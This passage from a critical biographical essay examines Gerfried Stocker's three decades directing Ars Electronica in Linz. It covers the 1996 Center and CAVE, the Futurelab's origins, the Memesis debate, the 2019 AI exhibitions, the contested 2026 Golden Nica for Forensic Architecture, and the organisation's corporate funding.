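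Hirsch claims that the Center "more than fulfilled" expectations, but Rhizome's *Linz Ground Zero*, a report on the 1996 festival, calls it a major disappointment and complains that any arcade game had more advanced virtual reality. The reviewer found the CAVE technically interesting but was bored by its content, a virtual gallery where people could spray graffiti on the exhibits.

This is one reviewer's opinion, written for people who already knew the field, while the Center was mainly for newcomers. The criticism of the content is still fair for 1996. The CAVE's best-known artwork, World Skin by Maurice Benayoun and Jean-Baptiste Barrière, dates from 1997 and won a Golden Nica in 1998. It sent visitors through a landscape of war photographs with a camera that erased whatever they photographed. The public's favourite, however, was Crayoland, a child's crayon drawing that people could walk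 around in.

In a 1996 text that Hirsch quotes, Stocker wrote that where people understand culture as technological evolution, the Center is "itself an art project of this culture". He seems to have meant that its makers would keep composing the institution, rather than treat it as a container for works. Horizontal Radio had rested on a similar idea, that the network was the work, and Stocker was now applying it to an institution with a staff and a municipal owner.

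The claim is harder to accept for a museum than for a radio project, because a city funds a museum to provide particular services. The claim also gave the director considerable freedom, since almost any change to the Center could count as part of the work.

### How the Futurelab began

The Futurelab, Ars Electronica's research and development laboratory, grew out of the crew that built the Center. A group of experts around Leopoldseder had already named and outlined such a laboratory in planning papers, but Stocker brought in Hörtner, who made it work. The two had met in a student dormitory in Graz in the 1980s, when Hörtner was studying telematics and civil engineering. Stocker later said he knew at once that he would need Hörtner for the job.

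Hörtner took charge of the installations, the servers and the network. His team worked in one room on the first floor of a small building behind the construction site. They sat facing the walls, each with several computers, and rolled their chairs to a table in the middle when someone called a meeting.

The group included Chris Mutter, Oliver Frommel, Dietmar Offenhuber and several others. Mutter, the Center's first system administrator, had recently won recognition at the Prix for his "Microsoft Hate Page" while Microsoft was a sponsor of the festival. Hörtner and a colleague, Jürgen Kern, spent several months in Chicago learning to run the CAVE. Back in Linz, someone got the shooting game Doom to work in it. Hörtner was playing alone at about three one morning when a monster attacked him from behind, and he went home.

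After the opening, the team had to keep everything running, and it went on experimenting with the equipment once the visitors had left. The laboratory became a separate part of the organisation during this phase. Hirsch dates its beginning to the autumn of 1996, while Ars Electronica's official biography credits Stocker with setting it up in 1995/96. The dates agree only if the first-floor team is counted as the laboratory before it had its own tasks.

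Those tasks soon included paid work. The founders wanted a studio that could support itself, and in its first year the Futurelab used the CAVE to simulate flows in turbines for MCE, a subsidiary of the Linz steel company voestalpine. Gustav Pomberger, a computer science professor at the University of Linz, was crucial in arranging such contracts. He had sat on Ars Electronica's supervisory board since 1995 and credited the city administration with the decision to establish the laboratory.

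Hirsch gives no budget, so the share that industry paid is unknown. He concedes that the laboratory was better at building daring prototypes than at turning them into profitable products. One prototype, ARSBOX, addressed the CAVE's main drawback, its reliance on supercomputers. The Futurelab and Pomberger's department built it to run on a cluster of ordinary PCs. The team finished it in 2001 and showed it in the United States the following year.

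The biographies tend to credit Stocker with setting up the Futurelab. According to SIGGRAPH's, for example, he led the team that did so. As director he was responsible for the lab, and he hired Hörtner, but Hirsch's details suggest that Hörtner assembled the team and ran its daily work.

### Memesis and its critics

Stocker's first festival coincided with the opening of the Center. He didn't want an insiders' event for the media art crowd with mostly theoretical discussions, which sounds like a comment on the Weibel years. Jutta Schmiederer, who had produced all of x-space's projects, now produced the festival. Two Catalan theatre groups opened it with a show that stretched across the bridge to the main square. The composer Michel Redolfi filled an indoor swimming pool with sounds that people could hear only underwater, and cameras tracked the swimmers so their movements changed what they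 heard.

The theme was still as theoretical as any before it. In the catalogue's preface, Stocker and Schöpf (1996) explain "Memesis" as a blend of "genesis" and "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind much as a gene spreads through a population. In *Memesis*, the opening statement for an internet debate that began in March, Stocker (1996) argued roughly that humans have evolved together with their tools, so no one can understand human evolution apart from technology. Memes, he continued, copy themselves through communication, first in language and now in global networks, and these networks might even give rise to a new, "post-biological" line of evolution. He added that he wanted to examine such visions critically rather than invent new utopias.

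The main attack came from Richard Barbrook of the University of Westminster, whose *Memesis Critique* (1996) went through the statement almost sentence by sentence. His most serious objection, a political one, was to Stocker's claim that genes unable to cope with technological reality would not survive the next millennium. Barbrook replied that such language had helped to send millions of people to the gas chambers. He argued that, in its milder form, this language revived Social Darwinism, which had presented market competition as a law of nature.

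Barbrook's other main objection was that the idea of memes copying themselves overlooks human work. People dig the trenches for the cables, build the computers and write the software, he argued, and without them the internet is "an inert mass of metal, plastic and sand". He also found a contradiction between Stocker's description of memes as self-replicating and his description of the networks' memory as human experience stored outside the body. Barbrook concluded that the whole argument was a version for Europeans of the "Californian Ideology", his term for radical talk that hides free-market politics.

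Some of this criticism is unfair. Stocker's sentence about genes is careless, but he doesn't recommend any policy in the short statement, let alone that one. The contradiction isn't real either, because words spread and change without anyone deciding that they should, even though people made every one of them. Barbrook's point about labour is much stronger. A theory in which culture copies itself explains little about who builds the networks, who pays and who profits, and Stocker doesn't raise those questions in his statement. The same objection applies to his description of the Center, which is also based on the idea that culture is technological evolution.

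Other participants answered Barbrook. *Critique and Defense of Memesis* granted that the biological analogies were loose and that memetics was so far little more than a "pop-theory", but blamed its undeveloped methods rather than the idea. *Re: Never Mind the Cyberbollocks* responded to a second text by Barbrook and accused him of nostalgia for the Paris of May 1968.

A third reply appears in the summary that the debate's moderator, the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink, wrote for Ars Electronica's catalogue. According to this reply, people who fear memes really fear progress, and the memes of the "anti-evolutionists" would perish because they promote only social decay. This rather helps Barbrook's case, because it treats survival as proof of merit, which is what he had objected to.

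The philosopher Herbert Hrachovec was more calmly sceptical. In the announcement of the debate, Rhizome's *Net Discussion on MEMESIS*, he calls the use of the concepts less than rigorous and treats the theme as an exercise in stretching the imagination, which may be the most sensible way to read it. Stocker's catalogue essay, also called *Memesis* (1996), kept the analogy with genes.

The organisers included their critics. The catalogue printed an essay by Hrachovec, and the symposium programme from Ars Electronica (1996) lists both Dawkins and Barbrook. In *The Design Center of Babble*, an interview for the festival's web journal, Van Weelden (1996) credited Barbrook with largely determining the character of the online debate.

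Opinions of the symposium varied. Rhizome's *Theory'n'suds at the Ars Electronica Festival* described the debate as interesting and praised the free beer at the opening. In Ringler and Kunzru's *A Dialogue*, Marie Ringler, of a Viennese institute for new media culture, found the symposium as unsatisfying as big conferences usually are, with few new ideas and a frustrating split between art and technology. Hari Kunzru of Wired magazine agreed, and could not believe he had heard artists there complain of "too much technology".

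## Three decades as director: interviews and press reports

Stocker still had the job thirty years after the Center opened. In a press release on its results for 2025, Ars Electronica gives his title as "künstlerischer Geschäftsführer" (artistic managing director) and names Markus Jandl as his commercial counterpart. At press conferences he appears under the English title Artistic Director.

He has shared the management for most of that time. Tribe introduced him in 1999 as co-director of the Center with Wolfgang Modera. Diethard Schwarzmair later held the commercial post, and Jandl holds it now. The festival also has its own managing director, Veronika Liebl. Ars Electronica's *Zukunft beginnt* (2026), the press kit for that year's festival, lists her with Stocker among the speakers.

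The official account of what he did in those years is one long sentence in the biography that Ars Electronica supplied to the Salzburg Festival. According to it, Stocker has overseen the programme of the organisation's international exhibitions since 2004. He also oversaw the planning and new contents of the enlarged Center from 2005 until it opened in 2009, the expansion of the festival from 2015, and the overhaul of the Center's contents and interior in 2019. The verb for all four is "overseen", which leaves unclear whether he drew up the plans himself or approved other people's.

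The enlarged Center stands on the site of the old one and has a glass facade with programmable lights. Hirsch's text gives 3,500 square metres of exhibition space, but the cover of the same book gives 6,500. The larger figure may be for the whole building.

From 2015 the festival's main site was Postcity, a disused postal building beside Linz's main station. It hosted eight festivals, the last in 2025. Ars Electronica (2025) counts 379 exhibits and 684 separate programme items that year, across 15 official sites and four associated ones.

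### How Stocker describes the job

Tribe asked Stocker in 1999 whether he missed making art. He replied that he took part in the process with the artists whose projects the Center commissioned. He called this "a kind of substitute" and found it challenging enough that he didn't miss his own work, although he sometimes felt an urgent need to pursue an idea. Directing had plausibly replaced making art by then, since Kunstradio's list of his broadcasts ends in 1995.

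Museums such as the Walker Art Center in Minneapolis were then starting to collect net art, art made for the internet. Stocker told Tribe that the Center built up documentation instead. He argued that the exchange between people over time is what matters in net art, and that nobody can collect it. He preferred to put money into production and thought that museums damage such works by collecting them.

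Stocker was speaking from experience, since ZEROnet and Horizontal Radio had left behind tapes and reports but no object. But a museum that collects a website can also maintain it, and without maintenance many works stop functioning once browsers and servers change. Stocker did not address this in his answer. His position was also convenient for him as the director of a museum that had no collection.

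He also claimed in 1999 that society, the third term in "art, technology and society", had become more important when he arrived in 1995. By then, he said, technology was no longer part of the future, so its social effects mattered more than utopian visions. The claim is a little self-flattering, since Ars Electronica traces all three words to its founding in 1979 and a shift in emphasis is hard to date precisely.

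In the 2022 interview, Paterno and Stocker discussed "Digitale Grundbildung" (basic digital education), which Austrian schools were about to introduce as a subject. Stocker wanted pupils to understand that new technologies are both tools and structures that change and shape society. He said a little programming does no harm, but compared the subject to history, which pupils learn to understand the world around them, not to become historians. He also said society was far behind in making technology serve the common good, and that progress was much too slow for him.

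The two interviews are 23 years apart and fairly consistent. In both, Stocker treats what people do with technology as more important than what it can do, which suggests that he means it. The interviews are good evidence of what he wants Ars Electronica to be, but not of what he personally did there, because the "we" in his answers may include anyone on a large staff, and Paterno assumes in the questions that the organisation grew under Stocker's leadership. The Center's exhibitions are a better test of whether he acted on these ideas.

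### The 2019 exhibitions on artificial intelligence

In early summer 2019 the Center reopened with almost entirely new contents under the title "Compass – Navigating the Future". The main theme was artificial intelligence, and the city provided extra money for the exhibitions.

Hirsch describes a small lobby display that looked unspectacular at first. Plain wall panels carried texts by GPT-2, a language model that the American organisation OpenAI had published that spring. When given a few sample sentences, GPT-2 wrote long continuations that were hard to tell from a person's writing. Visitors could try it on a tablet, next to an old Bible in a display case.

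In the Machine Learning Studio, visitors trained small race cars, which ran on cheap single-board computers, to get round a track. In training, a system adjusts itself to examples or feedback, so no engineer had to write rules for the driving. Other exhibits showed how such systems process images and how their training can make them biased. There was also a video of the Mona Lisa talking, which researchers had generated from the painting alone.

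When people asked Stocker whether artificial intelligence was dangerous, he answered that it can be, and that people therefore need to learn more about it. He said they need some depth of understanding to form a realistic opinion of a technology's potential and dangers and to decide what they want to do with it.

The exhibits fit this answer well, and also what he said three years later about structures and tools. The argument is strongest for dangers that an informed public can do something about, such as forged videos, and weaker where a few developers make the decisions. Training a toy car helps people understand how a model acquires its behaviour, but it gives them no more say in what OpenAI publishes.

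Stocker returned to artificial intelligence in June 2026, in a signed statement in the press kit for that year's prizes. He wrote that its development had raised fundamental questions about how people understand themselves and what it means to be human (Ars Electronica, 2026). He placed it alongside geopolitical conflict and climate change, and described a present whose frames of reference were shifting irreversibly. In 2019 he had presented AI mostly as something visitors could learn to handle. The darker tone may reflect a change of mind, or only the festival's title, "Negotiating Humanity".

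### The 2026 festival

Postcity was no longer available in 2026, and the festival moved to more than 40 sites in the inner city. In *Ars Electronica 2026*, Schwendinger (2026) reports that a culture company owned by the province of Upper Austria joined as a new partner and provided the central site. The organisers grouped the venues into three "hubs" to help people find their way. Ö1's *Ars Electronica 2026* (2026) lists these as the square around the central site, the university's medical campus, and a triangle of buildings by the Danube that included the Center. When Stocker presented the plans in March, the speakers included the artistic director of the Brucknerhaus, the concert hall that had lost the festival to the Center three decades earlier.

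The festival ran from 9 to 13 September and recorded 125,000 visits, its highest total so far. According to the news agency report *Rückkehr der Ars in die Linzer City bescherte Rekord an Besuchen* (News.at, 2026), Stocker said the greater visibility had drawn noticeably more local people.

The previous record, from 2025, was 122,000, so the increase was about 2.5 per cent. Both figures come from the organisers and count visits rather than people. Someone who walks between several small venues may well be counted more often than someone who spends the day in one large building, which makes the two years hard to compare. The number of contributors fell from 1,472 (from 83 countries) to a little over 1,200 (from 77). Stocker's remark about local visitors is plausible but includes no figure.

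Not all of the press was impressed. In *Ars-Electronica-Festival 2026*, written for the Berlin daily taz, Mustroph (2026) remarked drily that the festival had chosen no lesser motto than negotiating the future of humanity. The article's introduction calls the event a very grand exercise in "Selbstvergewisserung", or self-reassurance. The festival did make room for fairly blunt attacks on the technology industry, such as a work by Mediengruppe Bitnik that quoted a handbook against algorithmic control in pink lettering inside a church.

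### The Golden Nica for "A Cartography of Genocide"

The Prix drew 4,329 entries from 106 countries in 2026. The British research group Forensic Architecture won the Golden Nica in Interactive Art +, the category with the most entries, for "A Cartography of Genocide: Israel's Conduct in Gaza Since October 2023".

The work consists of an online map and an 827-page report. The map combines thousands of data points on attacks on civilians and civilian infrastructure, and on Israeli evacuation orders. Users can filter them by region, period and type of event, and look for connections, such as between the ground offensive and the destruction of medical facilities. Forensic Architecture concludes that the patterns point to an organised campaign to destroy life and the conditions for life in Gaza. The group gave the report to South Africa's legal team for its genocide case against Israel at the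 International Court of Justice.

Five jurors made the decision, and their published biographies list no post at Ars Electronica. The jurors praised the work for turning evidence into an interactive public resource and for applying advanced technology to documentation and accountability at a time when others use it for surveillance and war.

In Ars Electronica's press kit, Stocker himself notes that some people object to the word "genocide" in the title because they see it as relativising the historical singularity of the Holocaust. Forensic Architecture itself has also drawn objections. Kurier's *Ars Electronica* (2026) reports on the press conference and adds that pro-Israel observers class the group's activity and rhetoric as antisemitic, with a link to the organisation NGO Monitor. That charge concerns the group's work in general rather than this award.

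Stocker said he respected the jury's decision because a democracy has to be able to bear such tensions. But he also thought it necessary, particularly from an Austrian perspective, not to leave the decision unchallenged and to discuss its historical and political implications openly. He wrote that art is not the authority that decides when a war becomes genocide or when criticism of it becomes antisemitism. He rejected antisemitism and racism outright. According to News.at's *Ars Electronica* (2026), he also announced a conference on antisemitism in the digital age, while the mayor, Dietmar Prammer, backed the independent jury.

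Stocker said the decision should not go unchallenged, but he also said he did not want to take sides, so the challenge had to come from other people at the festival. That seems reasonable for a director whose prize depends on independent juries, because if he overruled one jury, people would have less reason to trust the next. His position leaves it unclear what he thought of the award.

In the agency report, Stocker says that the group makes patterns in the "Vergehen" (offences) of the Israeli military visible, which would come close to endorsing the group's findings. The press kit has almost the same sentence, but with the neutral word "Vorgehen" (conduct). Most likely, Stocker misspoke or the reporter misheard him, so the quotation is weak evidence that he endorses the findings.

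### Industry and the sponsors

The prize had also drawn sharp criticism the year before. The 2025 Golden Nica for New Animation Art went to "Requiem for an Exit" by Frode Oldereid and Thomas Kvam, a four-metre robot with a projected face that delivers a monologue about violence "coded in our DNA". This Haunted Inbox Where I Archive's *dispatch 007* (2025), a blog post by a visitor who transcribed the speech, criticizes the work for presenting genocide as biological fate rather than a matter of orders, camps and states. The blogger argues that the jury accepted technical brilliance in place of an argument. The post also notes that the festival's sponsor wall included the Israeli embassy in Vienna, and concludes that spectacle and funding together produced an "alibi".

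The criticism of the speech is detailed and mostly persuasive, although the wall text presents the work as an inquiry into whether such violence is an exception or a pattern. The criticism of the sponsorship is weaker, because the blogger gives no evidence that the embassy influenced the jury, and the following year's jury honoured a work that accuses Israel of genocide. The post cites earlier research by Forensic Architecture with approval.

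Companies are a more lasting issue than any one embassy. Stocker's official biography describes him as a consultant to many companies and institutions on creativity and innovation management, but names none of them. In September 2026 the Futurelab and a Toyota research company opened a joint exhibition at the Center. *Hello Worlds!* (2026), an announcement on the art site art-in.de, describes the exhibition's subject as what it means to be human when AI operates in robots and vehicles as well as on screens. As a carmaker, Toyota has an obvious interest in how the public answers that question.

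The closest Stocker came to a reply was in 2022, when Paterno asked him about the difficulties of bringing business, science, technology and art together. He said Ars Electronica had deliberately sat down "between all stools" from the start, which was sometimes uncomfortable but left it free to set its own rules for working together. He mentioned that year's workshops with BMW and the Japanese media company Nikkei alongside art from the Vatican Museums. He also said that people should not pursue technology purely for financial reasons.

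The freedom he describes is real only if Ars Electronica can afford to turn a partner down, so its financial accounts are better evidence of it than his metaphor.

### Who paid for the growth, and who did the work

In 2025 Ars Electronica had a budget of €27.004 million, €3.5 million more than the year before. OÖ Nachrichten's *Rekordjahr für die Linzer Ars Electronica* (2026) reports that the organisation earned two thirds of this itself. The city of Linz, which owns Ars Electronica, contributed €8.6 million in basic funding, or about 32 per cent.

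Much of the earned money comes from Solutions, a commercial branch under Michael Mondria that turns the organisation's research into products and exhibitions for clients. Its best seller is Deep Space, a room with projections measuring 16 by 9 metres on the wall and the floor, which succeeded the CAVE. The hardware alone costs €2.5 million, and a museum in Oulu, Finland, bought the eleventh Deep Space sold. Jandl said that no public money goes into Solutions and that its surplus helps pay for Ars Electronica's own museum, which he considers underfunded.

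Solutions has many clients, so no single company is likely to dictate terms, and basic funding from the city covers a good part of the costs regardless of what clients think. But a museum that relies on a commercial surplus always has a reason to stay attractive to business. In its results for 2025, the management, including Stocker, listed its growing appeal to clients from business and industry alongside its relevance to media art.

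Some of the success figures should also be read carefully. The same release cites more than 1.5 million visitors to a commissioned work in the Gasometer, an exhibition hall in Oberhausen, Germany. According to OÖ Nachrichten, the exhibition "Planet Ozean" drew that many people there between March 2024 and November 2025. If this is the exhibition in question, the figure covers about twenty months and counts visitors to the whole exhibition, not only to the commissioned work.

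Explaining the growth, Stocker told Paterno that Ars Electronica would never have achieved its reach without the many entries for its prizes and projects. In 2022 he estimated these at 2,000 to 3,000 a year, and the 2026 total was well above that range. However, the Prix, the festival and the plan for the Center all existed before he arrived.

Many other people did the work. The 2025 festival involved 51 co-curators, 398 employees and 440 partners, among whom Ars Electronica (2025) counts sponsors and funding bodies. The whole organisation had only 171.5 full-time posts that year, so many of the 398 employees were probably part-time or temporary. Jandl and Mondria have a more obvious claim than Stocker to credit for the record income, although Jandl himself says that Solutions gets its contacts through the festival and uses it to prove its expertise to clients.

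Stocker can most credibly claim credit for the programme. He presented the 2019 exhibitions and explained their purpose, and he wrote the statement that framed the 2026 prizes. He also stayed while mayors and commercial directors changed. His long service doesn't prove that he caused Ars Electronica's success, since public interest in digital technology grew enormously over those thirty years and would have helped any competent director. But the city kept him on through several expansions and paid for new exhibitions under his direction, which it would hardly have done if it thought the programme was failing.
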